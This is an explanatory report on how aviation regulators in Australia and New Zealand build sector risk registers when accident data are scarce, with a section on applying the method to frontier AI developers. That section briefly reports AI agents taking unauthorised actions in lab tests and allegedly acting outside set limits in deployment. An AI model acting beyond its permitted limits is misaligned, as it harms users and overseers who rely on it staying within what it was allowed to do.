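# Sector-wide risk registers for frontier AI developers when incident data are scarce

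## What a sector risk profile is and what scarce data means

A sector risk profile is a published description of the main safety risks shared by a group of similar organisations. It covers the causes of each risk, the measures that already reduce it, and the further actions the group and its regulator have agreed to take. Aviation regulators in Australia and New Zealand publish such profiles, and offshore petroleum and rail have close equivalents. The profile usually contains or draws on a table called the sector risk register, which has one row for each risk.

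Sector risk profiles belong to a style of regulation in which each firm manages its own safety systematically and the regulator checks that it does. A profile lets all the firms and the regulator work from the same list of risks. The people who compile it use accident records where they can, but many of the worst accidents are too rare to assess from records alone, so they need other evidence for those.

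### Hazard, risk and control at an airstrip

At a country airstrip, kangaroos in the long grass and a flock of birds that feeds beside the runway are hazards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), in which about twenty aviation authorities develop common guidance, adopts that definition in *Safety Management Terminology* (2022).

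A hazard can be present for years without hurting anyone. ICAO defines risk as the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences. At the airstrip, the consequence to worry about is a collision between an aircraft and an animal, known as a "wildlife strike". "Kangaroos near the runway" is a hazard, and "a landing aircraft hits a kangaroo" becomes a risk once someone has assigned it a likelihood and a severity. An operator can count kangaroos every morning even when there have been no collisions to count. A similar collision happened in June 2024, when a Royal Flying Doctor Service aircraft hit a cow while landing at a remote strip in Western Australia, according to *Interactive wildlife strike database published* (2024) by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator. Nobody on board was harmed.

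A control is a measure already in place that makes the harmful event less likely or less severe, such as a fence, or a patrol that drives birds off before a flight. A treatment is a further measure planned because the existing controls fall short. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) uses "risk treatment" more broadly, for any measure that reduces the likelihood or consequence of a strike. The narrower sense is more useful in a register because it distinguishes existing measures from planned ones.

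A risk register records all this in a single row. The row below is invented, but its measures and review interval come from CASA's *Wildlife hazard management* (2026), an advisory circular for aerodromes.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | Kangaroos and feeding birds close to the runway |
| Risk | An aircraft hits an animal on take-off or landing |
| Causes | Long grass, standing water, gaps under the fence, a rubbish tip nearby |
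| Controls in place | Perimeter fence, mowing, patrols to disperse animals |
| Risk owner | The aerodrome operator |
| Rating | 3B (likelihood "remote", severity "hazardous") |
| Treatment | Bury the lower edge of the fence; take up the tip with the local planning authority |
| Review | Every year, and after any significant wildlife event |

The risk owner is the party answerable for managing the risk. The rating comes from an ICAO grid that runs from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible) for severity. CASA explains in *Safety risk management* (2014), a practical guide for operators, that both are necessary because a serious fire in flight, though unlikely, is catastrophic and so ranks above a birdstrike, which is much more common but usually does less damage. On the grid, the fire might be 2A and the birdstrike 4D. To rank those codes, somebody has to decide how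 much extra likelihood outweighs a step in severity, and a register's column of ratings can hide that judgement.

A firm keeps its register as part of a safety management system (SMS), its organised process for finding hazards, assessing risks, applying controls and checking that they work. Checking the controls deserves as much attention as keeping the register. When the control is a fire extinguisher on board, for example, CASA advises operators to ask whether the crew know how to use it and whether anyone maintains it. Under the circular, aerodromes should likewise enter wildlife in their hazard register, monitor whether each measure works, and investigate every strike through the SMS.

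### State, sector and firm

SM ICG's *Sector Safety Risk Profiling at the State Level* (2020) places the sector profile between a single firm's register and the view of a country's aviation authority, which is much wider but much less detailed.

The State Safety Programme is the top level and comprises all the regulations and activities a country uses to try to improve aviation safety. Each firm's SMS is the bottom level. The sector risk profile sits between them and covers a sector, which SM ICG defines as a group of related services, organisations, activities or products with similar characteristics. Its examples are fairly narrow: helicopter tours, livestock mustering, air ambulances and flight training. Organisations that do similar work in similar conditions probably face similar risks, and the whole method depends on that assumption.

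Firms supply the sector profile with their safety data and their experts' knowledge of where barriers fail. The regulator's staff add accident and incident reports, including voluntary ones, and what they have learned from overseeing the industry. In return, the firms receive a set of risk statements and an action plan with an owner and a date for each control. Each firm then decides which statements apply to it and works those into its own SMS. SM ICG expects a profile's greatest value to come from this last step, as does New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority in *Sector Risk Profiling*.

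The sector and the State have a similar exchange. The State sets safety objectives, with which the sector's objectives must align. The authority uses the profile to decide where to direct its rules and resources, and can draw on it for the National Aviation Safety Plan. A change in the State's objectives may prompt a review of the profile, as may the results of the regulator's oversight of firms' SMSs, which SM ICG lists among the matters for periodic review.

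SM ICG observes that regulators have traditionally inspected firms more or less one by one, or grouped them into categories as wide as "general aviation". An inspector at one aerodrome can find a hole in the fence, but is badly placed to notice a trend that shows up only across many aerodromes, or a problem that no single operator can solve. For example, CASA's profile for aerodromes without air traffic control reports, under the heading *Issue: wildlife* (2024), that permits to kill problem animals have become harder to obtain while kangaroo and dingo numbers rise. This means a risk control is weakening across the sector, though it would look like a local nuisance in a report on one aerodrome.

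A profile also gives firms access to other firms' experience, which inspection does not. CASA's 2014 guide already advised operators to ask similar organisations what hazards they had found and what they had done about them. A profile gathers this information once for the whole sector.

A sector risk profile describes a sector's risks but doesn't show whether a particular safeguard is in place, so it doesn't replace inspection. Participation in SM ICG's scheme is voluntary, so the firms with the most to hide may contribute the least. SM ICG says such work can reduce a sector's accident rate, but it offers no before-and-after figures, which would be hard to produce in a sector with few accidents.

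### Accidents, precursors and measurements

SM ICG wants experts' ratings tested against data as far as possible. How far this is possible depends on which of three distinct kinds of data a sector has: data on accidents with severe harm, data on precursors, and measurements of hazards or controls.

Accidents are the most direct evidence of risk and usually the scarcest. ICAO counts an event as an accident only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft goes missing or is seriously damaged. Its definition explicitly excludes minor damage from bird strikes, including a hole in the radome, the cover that protects the radar.

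A precursor is an event that did not cause the accident of concern but could have led to it if other controls had failed. ICAO's category of "serious incident" covers the most serious precursors, and ICAO notes that "the difference between an accident and a serious incident lies only in the result". Most wildlife strikes are less serious precursors. Near misses are also precursors, and CASA wants aerodromes to use them alongside strikes when they assess risk.

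An aerodrome can collect measurements without waiting for a mishap. It can log the species and number of birds each day, the time and weather, what the patrol did and whether it worked. It can also inspect the fence for signs of digging. CASA suggests weekly monitoring where the hazard is low and monitoring at every aircraft movement, or continuously, where it is high, so the places with the most birds also collect the most data. Safety managers call these measurements leading indicators because they bear on what may happen next, while counts of past accidents and strikes are lagging indicators.

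Australia's birdstrike record shows that a sector can have plenty of data on incidents but almost none on fatal accidents. The country had 14,571 reported birdstrikes from 2004 through 2013 (Werfelman, 2015). The ATSB's report on those ten years classed 98.7% of them as low risk and found no civilian death from a birdstrike in data going back to 1969. Two fatal crashes followed in 2022, one after a helicopter hit a wedge-tailed eagle in New South Wales and the other after a crop-spraying aircraft hit a bustard in Queensland.

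More than four decades without a death did not mean that the risk was zero. The ICAO grid makes that mistake somewhat easier to make, because it describes "improbable" as "not known to have occurred". An operator who looked only at the national record in 2021 could have chosen that label for a fatal birdstrike in good faith.

Australian Aviation's *ATSB launches interactive wildlife strike database* gives 24,106 reported birdstrikes from 2008 to 2022, including the two crashes, or roughly one crash for every 12,000 strikes. That rate rests on only two events. It is also a poor guide to the risk for either large airliners or small aircraft, because most of the strikes in Werfelman's ten-year count involved large airliners, while both crashes involved small aircraft. Splitting the data by sector makes the comparison fairer but leaves each sector with even fewer accidents, possibly none.

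Precursors are plentiful by comparison, but some are more informative than others. The ATSB's *Latest birdstrike and wildlife strikes stats released* reports 16,626 confirmed birdstrikes between 2008 and 2017. In about one in ten strikes on turbofan aircraft, the type that includes most airliners, a bird went into an engine. In 11 cases, birds went into two engines. Anyone worried about losing an airliner would learn more from those 11 cases than from thousands of strikes that only smeared a windscreen, but a plain total counts them all equally.

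A total can also rise without any increase in danger. Reported strikes rose from 1,644 in 2012 to 1,769 in 2013, yet Werfelman reports that the rate per 10,000 aircraft movements had fallen slightly in recent years. Movements are the exposure here, meaning the amount of activity over which events are counted. Without exposure data, readers can mistake a busier sector for a more dangerous one.

Scarce data means too few severe accidents to give a usable rate. Such a sector can still have thousands of precursors and daily measurements of its hazards. The harder case is what ICAO calls "emerging safety issues", which are risks that might affect safety in future but have too little data of any sort for the usual analysis.

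### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, have scarce data of this kind. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The list only approximates the sector because it includes no Chinese developers.

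These companies do have measurements of hazard, because most of the frameworks call for tests of dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. They also have precursors, many of them involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen OpenAI and Anthropic agents take unauthorised actions in tests. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging at least 80 cases of its agents acting outside set limits. OpenAI disputes the suit. The 80 alleged cases are hard to interpret without the number of agent runs, the equivalent of aircraft movements.

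No AI catastrophe is on record, so no one can calculate a rate from past cases. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, an account of the year's most serious breach, mentions catastrophic damage only as a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Whether these companies could use a sector risk profile depends on how regulators build one and get firms to act on it, and on how anyone can rate a risk that has not yet caused an accident. It also depends on whether a method designed for sectors with many operators still works when there are about a dozen, all of them competitors.

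## How aviation regulators build a sector risk register

Regulators in Australia and New Zealand both start from accident and incident records, surveys of operators, and workshops where operators and the regulator's staff discuss what could go wrong. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) had workshop participants rate every risk on a grid. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA NZ) adopted the Australian method, but by 2018 it was putting most of its effort into choosing actions.

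In *The development of the sector risk profiling methodology*, Lin, Fernandes and colleagues (2017) describe the Australian method and apply it to small passenger and freight aeroplanes. Most of them worked at CASA, so the paper is the developers' account, not an outside evaluation.

### Gathering the data

CASA divides Australian flying into 12 sectors. The small-aeroplane transport sector covers fixed-wing aircraft with up to nine passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight below 8,618 kg. About 180 operators fly some 760 of these aeroplanes for a total of 380,000 hours a year. Charter flights make up 86% of the hours and scheduled services the rest.

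From 2006 to 2014 the sector had 115 accidents. Seven were fatal and killed nine people. That works out at 33.7 accidents per million flight hours, against 0.9 for domestic airliners with 98 seats or more. The total is large enough to show that small aeroplanes have a problem, but seven fatal accidents don't go far once a register divides them among a dozen or more risks. Most rows will have one or none. (A later section takes up the margin of error on counts like these.)

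In Phase 1 of the method, CASA's analysts first combine databases that different bodies keep for their own purposes. CASA holds the operators' certificates, the aircraft register, reports of mechanical defects and inspection results. The ATSB supplies records of accidents and incidents, the factors behind them and a risk score for each event. A government statistics bureau supplies flight hours and departures, which measure exposure. Once the analysts have matched these data by operator and aircraft type, they can see how much each operator flies, what has gone wrong and which rules it has broken. CASA then adds two surveys, one of operators and one of its own inspectors.

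This groundwork can be useful even without a register. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2018) accompanied rules that aligned the requirements for charter and scheduled flights in smaller aeroplanes. It cites the small-aeroplane profile's finding that the accident rate was 11 times greater for charter flights than for scheduled ones, and describes a significant disparity between low-capacity charter and scheduled flights over two decades. Such differences are a difficulty for the method, because Lin and colleagues require the organisations in a sector to be highly alike. A single rating for the whole sector averages over charter and scheduled operators with quite different accident rates.

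### The two workshops

CASA invited up to ten people from the sector to both workshops. They included certificate holders, chief pilots, maintenance engineers, safety managers and an industry association. A reference group of CASA inspectors and rule writers worked alongside them.

At the first workshop, participants reviewed CASA's report on the state of the sector and agreed on six objectives, including safe and efficient operation, competent staff and better reporting of hazards. They then listed the sector's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, used these to list hazards, and identified a risk for each hazard.

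At the second workshop, a small group turned this list into a register. They grouped hazards that can lead to the same accident. For example, they listed animals near aerodromes, seasonal bird movements and night flying as causes of one risk, collision with wildlife. For each risk, they filled in a row with the same fields as the airstrip example, including causes, controls, treatments and a review date. They also recorded the impacts, the parties and objectives affected, who runs each control, who owns each treatment, and a residual rating, which assumes that the treatments are in place.

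Participants add treatments only where the rating is above the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") limit, roughly the point beyond which the cost of reducing the risk further would far outweigh the benefit. They can also use the objectives column to check for missing risks. If no risk affects an objective, either the objective has little to do with safety or the group has missed a risk. This check takes no extra work, but it catches only missing risks that would affect a listed objective.

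CASA took the draft back to its own staff and to the sector in a series of short video workshops, then published a simplified version. Each row has its own review date, and Lin and colleagues say incident trends and annual safety forums should prompt updates in between. The next section covers Phase 3, in which CASA compares the register with each operator's own.

Participants are told to rate the most credible consequence of an event, not the worst case. Almost anything that goes wrong in an aeroplane could kill everyone on board, so worst-case ratings would hardly distinguish one risk from another. But this instruction can lead participants to underrate rare disasters, because the most credible consequence can be far milder than the average one. Suppose 999 birdstrikes in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the other one destroys a $20 million aircraft. The most credible cost is $1,000, while the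 average is about $21,000. A register can avoid this error by listing the routine strike and the fatal strike in separate rows.

CASA's *Sector Risk Profile for the aerial mustering sector* (2021), which dates from 2015, includes the public version of a finished register with 16 rows. The sector consisted of 134 operators who herded livestock by helicopter. The first risk, rated High, is that CASA is not visible enough in the outback to deter unauthorised operators, and CASA is listed as its owner. Another is confusing advice about changes to the rules. Accident statistics alone would be unlikely to produce either entry, and a regulator working alone might not have volunteered them.

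The published rows are less useful for checking the reasoning behind them, because CASA included the causes, controls, likelihoods and consequences only in the full version. Some rows also overlap. Row 3 is a lack of mentoring for inexperienced pilots and row 4 is loss of control in flight, but poor mentoring is surely one reason pilots lose control. Adding up the rows would therefore count some accidents twice.

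The treatments also look weak. Fourteen of the 16 risks have a treatment, but the participants expected only four of those 14 to drop to a lower band. Nine rows rely at least partly on an industry body to run mentoring, share spare parts or pass on advice, but the sector had no such body. CASA listed setting one up as a further action.

### The matrix and the wildlife row

The rating comes from a risk matrix that plots likelihood against consequence, like ICAO's, but with six categories of each. Lin and colleagues insist that both scales rise by the same factor. If that factor is ten, each step up in likelihood means an event is ten times as frequent, and each step up in consequence means it is ten times as severe.

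Equal steps let participants trade likelihood against consequence. A risk's expected harm is its frequency multiplied by the harm each time, so it is proportional to 10^*i* × 10^*j* = 10^(*i*+*j*), where *i* is the likelihood category and *j* the consequence category. Risks with the same sum therefore have the same expected harm, so a risk with likelihood 4 and consequence 3 is equivalent to one with likelihood 3 and consequence 4. For example, a $100,000 loss every ten years and a $1 million loss every hundred years both average $10,000 a year.

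Equal sums represent equal expected harm only if likelihood and consequence rise by the same factor per category. If likelihood rose tenfold per category but consequence only threefold, moving up one category in likelihood and down one in consequence would leave the sum unchanged while more than tripling the expected harm. The tenfold rule sets how much extra likelihood offsets a step in severity, which ICAO's codes leave open. Using the rule means assuming that one accident with ten deaths is as bad as ten accidents with one death each. People who consider the single larger accident worse would want a different grid.

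Lin and colleagues give the wildlife risk as their example of a row:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | Collision with wildlife in flight |
| Primary risk owner | Aircraft operator |
| Current controls | Aerodrome wildlife management plan; aerodrome reports to operators; flight crew training |
| Current rating | Medium, 7c |
| Treatment 1 | Better reports from the aerodrome's reporting officer (aerodrome owner) |
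| Treatment 2 | Better reports from aircraft operators to that officer (aircraft operator) |
| Treatment 3 | A whole-of-government approach to aerodrome hazards (CASA, the infrastructure department, Airservices Australia) |
| Treatment 4 | Wider use of an expert group's recommended practices (CASA, aircraft and aerodrome operators) |
| Residual rating | Medium, 6c |
| Review | 2017 |

The paper's text never states how much risk one point represents. If the number follows the sum of the two categories, as the tenfold rule suggests, one point is a tenfold difference in risk. The rating includes the letter for "backwards transparency", presumably so that a reader can trace the rating back to a likelihood and a consequence.

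On that reading, the fall from 7c to 6c means the participants thought the four treatments would cut the expected harm from wildlife collisions about tenfold. That is a large reduction to expect, because two of them only improve reporting, which would probably raise the number of recorded strikes before it prevented any.

A one-point fall may also mean much less. Each category covers a tenfold range, so a risk just above a boundary can drop a category after a slight improvement, while a risk at the top of a category could fall almost a hundredfold and drop only one category. Participants could remove most of the doubt by writing the frequencies they had in mind, before and after treatment, next to the rating.

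### Opinion as the main evidence

The participants could use ATSB statistics to estimate likelihoods, but they relied mainly on their own opinions. Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage over assessments by risk specialists who may lack operational experience.

Over the ten years to 2012, 66 aircraft had accidents in commercial mustering, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau received reports of only 16 incidents and serious incidents. Near misses should outnumber accidents, so the Civil Aviation Safety Authority concluded that the sector was significantly under-reporting. An analyst relying on that database alone would learn very little about near misses, while pilots who muster for a living know a fair amount about them.

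But ten people are a small sample of 180 operators. They also have a stake in the rating, since one above the ALARP limit creates work, some of which falls on them. The residual rating is even weaker evidence, because it is a forecast of how well the treatments will work, made by the people who have just devised them.

SM ICG published its advice to validate expert opinion against data three years after Lin and colleagues' paper. The Australian participants reviewed data at the first workshop, but Lin and colleagues describe validating the finished ratings through more workshops. Those can correct a careless entry but not a belief that everyone in the trade shares. For a common event such as a birdstrike, CASA could have compared the participants' likelihood rating with the ATSB's count. It had no such count for a fatal accident with no precedent, so the way an organiser questions experts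 matters more in those cases. A later section covers structured methods for questioning experts.

### What risk matrices get wrong

Even when the opinions entered in a risk matrix are accurate, the matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different size, a fault known as range compression. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the standard criticism, Cox (2008) calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. He also observed that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

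Equal tenfold steps don't prevent this. Take an operator with two invented risks and a grid whose rating is the sum of the two categories:

| | Landing-gear collapse | Runway overrun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 0.08 a year (once in 12.5 years) | 0.0125 a year (once in 80 years) |
| Likelihood category | 4 (0.01 to 0.1 a year) | 4 (0.01 to 0.1 a year) |
| Cost each time | $0.9 million | $1.2 million |
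| Consequence category | 3 ($0.1 million to $1 million) | 4 ($1 million to $10 million) |
| Rating | 7 | 8 |
| Expected cost | $72,000 a year | $15,000 a year |

The overrun gets the higher rating even though the gear collapse costs nearly five times as much in an average year. This happens because the categories are so wide that the two cells' ranges overlap. Risks in the gear collapse's cell can cost from $1,000 to $100,000 a year, and those in the overrun's cell from $10,000 to $1 million.

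On this grid, a one-point difference can hide an error of up to tenfold, but risks two or more points apart will be in the right order if participants have put each one in the right category. Readers can therefore put some trust in a two-point gap but not much in a one-point gap, such as the one between 7c and 6c.

Cox's harshest result is that a random ranking can be more accurate than a risk matrix when more frequent risks tend to be less severe. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains his proof. Suppose a two-by-two matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5, and the two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is rated Medium because one score is in the upper half, but its expected harm is only 0.035. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated Low because both scores are in the lower half, but its expected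 harm is 0.14. Every Medium risk on this matrix has lower expected harm than every Low one.

Safety risks often follow this pattern, because small mishaps are common and disasters are rare. A matrix with equal tenfold steps handles such risks better than the small grid does, but still not well. A risk that is ten times rarer and ten times worse than another lies on the same line of equal ratings, so the matrix hardly separates them, although that is its purpose.

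Later work in petroleum engineering found similar faults in practice. The trade magazine JPT describes a review that searched an industry database for papers on risk matrices and selected 30 of the 527 results, all of which recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. It lists known deficiencies including range compression and centring bias, people's tendency to choose middle categories. Ten of the 16 risks in CASA's mustering register are currently rated Medium. Those ratings may all be correct, but centring bias would produce the same pattern.

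Talbot (2018) accepts Cox's criticisms of risk matrices and adds that they ignore timeframes and can oversimplify risks that change quickly. But he replies that no tool can consistently compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, that any tool can give different risks the same rating, and that deciding where to spend resources is the risk manager's job. Elsewhere, Talbot argues that a matrix helps a facilitated workshop produce timely results and presents them concisely, though he warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He also objects that Cox's paper has a poor consequence table and no proper descriptions of likelihood, so it does not test matrices at their best.

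Talbot's claim that no tool can do better is too strong. Anyone who knows the frequency and cost of two risks can multiply frequency by cost for each and compare the results, as in the table above. His argument is stronger when nobody knows those numbers. If experienced pilots can say only that an accident happens between once in ten years and once in a hundred, putting their estimate in a matrix loses little information, and a more precise figure would be mostly made up.

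Talbot's point about resources fits the Australian method poorly, because in that method a rating above the ALARP limit triggers further treatment. A better table of consequences doesn't eliminate ranking errors either, since the gear-collapse example has clear definitions and still produces one. Talbot's argument about workshops is stronger. Ten busy people can fill in a matrix in the time they have, and arguing over a category may bring out hidden disagreements. It makes sense to use the matrix for that conversation and to keep the underlying estimates, as ranges, for any ranking that follows.

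### New Zealand puts actions first

In 2018 CAA NZ published a new profile of "Part 135" operators, named after the part of the aviation rules that governs them. CAA NZ's *Sector Risk Profile of Part 135 Helicopter and Small Aeroplane Operations* (2019) includes that profile and a progress update. The sector is close in size to the Australian one. It had 160 operators in April 2019, 102 of which flew only helicopters.

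CAA NZ began with the 17 risk themes from its own 2015 profile and also looked at the Australian profile. In September 2017 it sent operators a voluntary, anonymous survey, *Part 135 Helicopter and Small Aeroplane Operations*, which asked for up to three reasons why each risk existed. Of the 177 people invited, 37 (21%) replied. Because the survey was anonymous, CAA NZ could not easily tell who had not replied.

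About 100 people took part in the three open workshops in Wellington, Christchurch and Auckland that November, roughly ten times the number of sector participants in the Australian case. Participants in each workshop reviewed and extended the work of the one before. For every risk, they chose the three causes most worth tackling, and for every cause, they chose the three most important controls that were missing or too weak. They then suggested actions to create or strengthen those controls.

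This produced 14 risk themes, 92 controls and 146 possible actions, according to CAA NZ's *Part 135 Helicopter and Small Aeroplane Operations Sector Risk Profile*, a companion document with the full list. A panel of the regulator's specialists condensed the themes to nine and the actions to 47. About 30 people reviewed the shorter list at a fourth workshop, in Queenstown in February 2018. They suggested wording changes and some further actions, but no new risks.

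CAA NZ's table is laid out differently from the Australian register. It lists commercial pressure as one cause of "flying when unfit to fly", and the regulator's attention to operators' finances as a control that needs strengthening. The matching action is for the regulator to review how it certifies operators, to be confident that applicants have the resources to fly safely. The last column names whoever is best placed to act. The table has no columns for likelihood, consequence or rating.

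CAA NZ made this choice deliberately. It argued that earlier profiles, in New Zealand and abroad, had concentrated on finding risks, causes and existing controls. It thought finding actions that would reduce the risks was more important, and accepted a less comprehensive analysis of each risk in return. The mustering register, with its full set of ratings but rather feeble treatments, is an example of what CAA NZ wanted to avoid. CAA NZ could also skip some of the analysis because the 2015 profile had already given it a list of risks, which a sector starting from nothing would not have.

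Many of the New Zealand themes would be hard to rate in any case, because they are conditions that contribute to many different accidents. Before a workshop could rate the likelihood of "inadequate flight crew competency" or "regulator expectations for participants are unclear", it would have to decide which event it was rating.

Without ratings, CAA NZ's panel still had to prioritise, and it chose 47 of 146 actions without publishing a score for any of them. Operators who disagree with its choices have no score to dispute, whereas an operator who disagrees with a 7c can dispute the rating itself. CAA NZ did publish the actions it left out, so operators can still adopt them.

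The profile's later check against data was fairly undemanding. Before a progress workshop in March 2019, CAA NZ went through its accident and incident reports, displayed cases under each of the nine risks and concluded that all nine were still relevant. Sorting cases under existing headings can confirm that those risks are real but can't easily reveal one that is missing. A better test would have been to count how many reports in a random sample fitted none of the nine.

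CASA's public profiles have since moved closer to New Zealand's. CASA's *Using our sector safety risk profiles* describes a format that covers the relevant regulations, past occurrences, and current issues with suggested actions, and does not mention matrix ratings. CASA still holds workshops, and one in November 2022 produced the successor to the small-aeroplane profile, according to its *Sector threats, issues and hazards* (2023). The most recent workshop, on recreational flying, was at a Queensland flying club on 9 May 2026, where participants reviewed data from 2015 to 2025, according to its *Recreational flying (RAAus) sector safety risk profile*.

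The data are not always so recent. CASA's *Sector safety performance* (2023), part of the successor profile for small aeroplanes, charts accidents from 2014 to 2020 but was published in September 2023, when its newest figures were almost three years old. That delay may be tolerable for aeroplanes that stay in service for decades, but in a sector whose equipment changes every few months, the profile would describe equipment that operators had already replaced.

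## How the register reaches the individual firm

After a regulator publishes a sector risk profile, each firm compares it with its own risk register and decides what to change. The regulator can likewise compare the profile with its inspections. Lin and colleagues call this assurance mapping, and it is the main part of Phase 3 of the Australian method. Australia and New Zealand require air transport operators to have a safety management system, but mostly only advise operators to use the profile.

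### What the firm does

A firm takes the risk statements one at a time and decides whether each applies to it. CAA NZ suggests doing this as a group discussion, which makes sense because a pilot and an accountant may disagree about commercial pressure to fly. An operator that never leaves Australia might skip the blocking of GPS signals because CASA's business aviation profile lists it under "international", but CASA adds that blocking also happens in Australia. When a firm decides that a risk doesn't apply, it should write down why, so that it can reconsider if it buys a different aircraft or starts flying somewhere new.

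For each risk that applies, the firm looks for the matching row in its own register and compares the causes and controls. The firm may have no such row, or it may have missed a cause or lack a control that other firms rely on. It records each gap and assigns someone to carry out a treatment by a set date. Once the treatment is in place, it becomes a control, and the firm can rate the risk again.

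The firm also needs a way to tell whether the control is working. CASA's advisory circular *Safety management systems for air transport operations* (2025) defines a safety performance indicator as any data-based measure of progress towards a firm's safety objectives. A safety performance target is the level the firm wants that measure to reach. For wildlife, the indicator might be the share of landings at unfenced strips made after a check for animals, and the target might be 95%.

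A firm can do this only if the regulator publishes enough detail. CAA NZ publishes causes, controls and actions for every risk. The public mustering register omits causes and controls, so an operator could check whether it had listed the same risks but not whether it managed them in the same way. CASA now also publishes bowties, which are diagrams of an event's causes and consequences with the controls between them, and these supply some of the missing detail. But a national list doesn't show how large a risk is for one firm. Aviation firms have to judge that themselves, whereas a rail tool covered in a later section scales the national risk to a single operator.

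CAA NZ warns that its profile is a snapshot and that firms will have other risks that matter just as much to them. It also asks firms to share their controls with competitors, perhaps on a safety page on their websites.

### An invented example

Suppose Firm A flies charters to nine remote airstrips, and Firm B runs scenic flights from a town aerodrome with a control tower. The table compares three sector risks with each firm's register and the regulator's last inspection.

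| Sector risk | Firm | Firm's register | Last inspection | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision with wildlife | A | Relies on reports from aerodromes, but four strips have nobody to send them | Did not cover it | A arranges for someone to check those strips before each landing; an inspector visits one of them |
| Collision with wildlife | B | Lists the same controls as the sector register | Found the controls working | No change; B keeps counting strikes |
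| Flying when unfit to fly | A | Limits duty hours but has no control for commercial pressure | Checked rosters only | A lets pilots refuse a flight without losing pay; an inspector interviews pilots |
| Flying when unfit to fly | B | No entry | Did not cover it | B assesses the risk and adds a row; the inspector brings the next visit forward |
| Mid-air collision near an aerodrome without a tower | A | Lists the same controls as the sector register | Found the controls working | No change; A keeps counting near misses |
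| Mid-air collision near an aerodrome without a tower | B | "Does not apply" | Did not cover it | An inspector finds two landings a month at an aerodrome without a tower; B adds a row |

Some of these gaps are in the inspections by the regulator, CASA. On fitness to fly, its inspector checked only rosters at Firm A and nothing at Firm B, so the inspections are missing part of a risk that the sector considers important. Lin and colleagues therefore want CASA to map the scope of its inspections against the register.

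The comparison can also expose mistakes in the sector register. If dozens of firms discover that nobody reports wildlife at their remote strips, the workshop rated the risk by assuming a control that much of the sector didn't have. The regulator should correct the sector's rating as well as the firms' registers.

A matching row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm could copy the sector register into its own and show no gaps. Inspectors therefore need to test some of the matching rows too, for example by asking Firm B's pilots when they last received a wildlife report. The method also assumes each firm has a register to compare. For frontier AI developers, the nearest equivalent is the frontier safety framework.

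Lin and colleagues set out these stages as work still to be done and don't report the results of a completed mapping.

### Sector indicators

The regulator can also track indicators for the whole sector. Lin and colleagues propose deriving these indicators from the sector register and using incident data from firms' own registers to report trends.

Pooling helps because one firm usually has too few events to show a trend. Suppose wildlife strikes happen five times in every 10,000 aircraft movements. A firm with 2,000 movements a year would expect one strike. If its risk doubled, it would expect two, but it could easily have two in an ordinary year. A hundred such firms would expect 100 strikes, and a rise to 200 would be unmistakable. This works only if the firms count strikes the same way and also report their movements.

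SM ICG advises sectors to review whether firms are implementing the controls as expected and whether the controls are effective. A sector needs separate indicators for each. If every firm has trained its crews and strikes haven't fallen, the training may not work, but if only a third of firms have trained their crews, it's too early to tell whether the training works.

### Required or advised

Under regulation 119.190, Australian air transport operators need a safety management system (SMS). The Civil Aviation Safety Authority's circular on the regulation states that, among other things, a firm must have a safety policy signed by its accountable manager and "must have appointed a competent safety manager". However, some operators had permission to defer their SMS as of March 2025.

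CASA uses softer language about risks identified outside the firm. Operators "are recommended to consider" the risks in the National Aviation Safety Plan. They "are encouraged to be informed" about the State Safety Programme, but they don't have to state in their SMS that they have considered it.

CASA's general advice on its sector safety risk profiles (SSRPs) is similar: "We encourage using SSRPs to inform your risk management activities". It tells operators of larger aeroplanes that they "should consider these issues", and business operators that they "should be aware of these risks". The profile for aerodromes with air traffic control is more demanding, saying that where a risk is relevant, "you must have appropriate mitigation strategies in place". That "must" probably restates a duty operators already have, and it applies to controlling the risk, not to using the profile. A firm that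 controlled all its risks without opening the profile would therefore have done nothing wrong, but one that missed a relevant risk would find it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

Some firms are covered by a sector risk profile but are not required to have an SMS. CASA's *Business aviation sector safety risk profile* covers operators whose business flying is not for hire or reward. The SMS rule for air transport doesn't apply to that flying, although some of these operators also hold certificates for other work.

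New Zealand's position was a little firmer. In its May 2019 update, CAA NZ said that participants "are still expected to be considering and addressing the relevant risks", either in their SMS or under workplace safety law. It added that inspectors would look specifically at how firms had done so, which gives firms a practical reason to read the profile.

A profile can also affect firms that ignore it if the government uses it to change the law, as it used the small-aeroplane profile to change the charter rules. According to the Federal Register of Legislation, charter flights previously had lower baseline standards than scheduled flights, even though operators often used identical aircraft for both.

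### Whether inspections followed the profiles

CASA was slow to connect its inspections to sector risks. In a reopened investigation, the ATSB found that CASA's procedures for planning an audit did not formally include the hazards of an operator's particular activities or the controls that mattered for them. The ATSB's *Regulatory surveillance* also records that CASA had many types of information about charter operators but had not combined them into a useful profile of each one.

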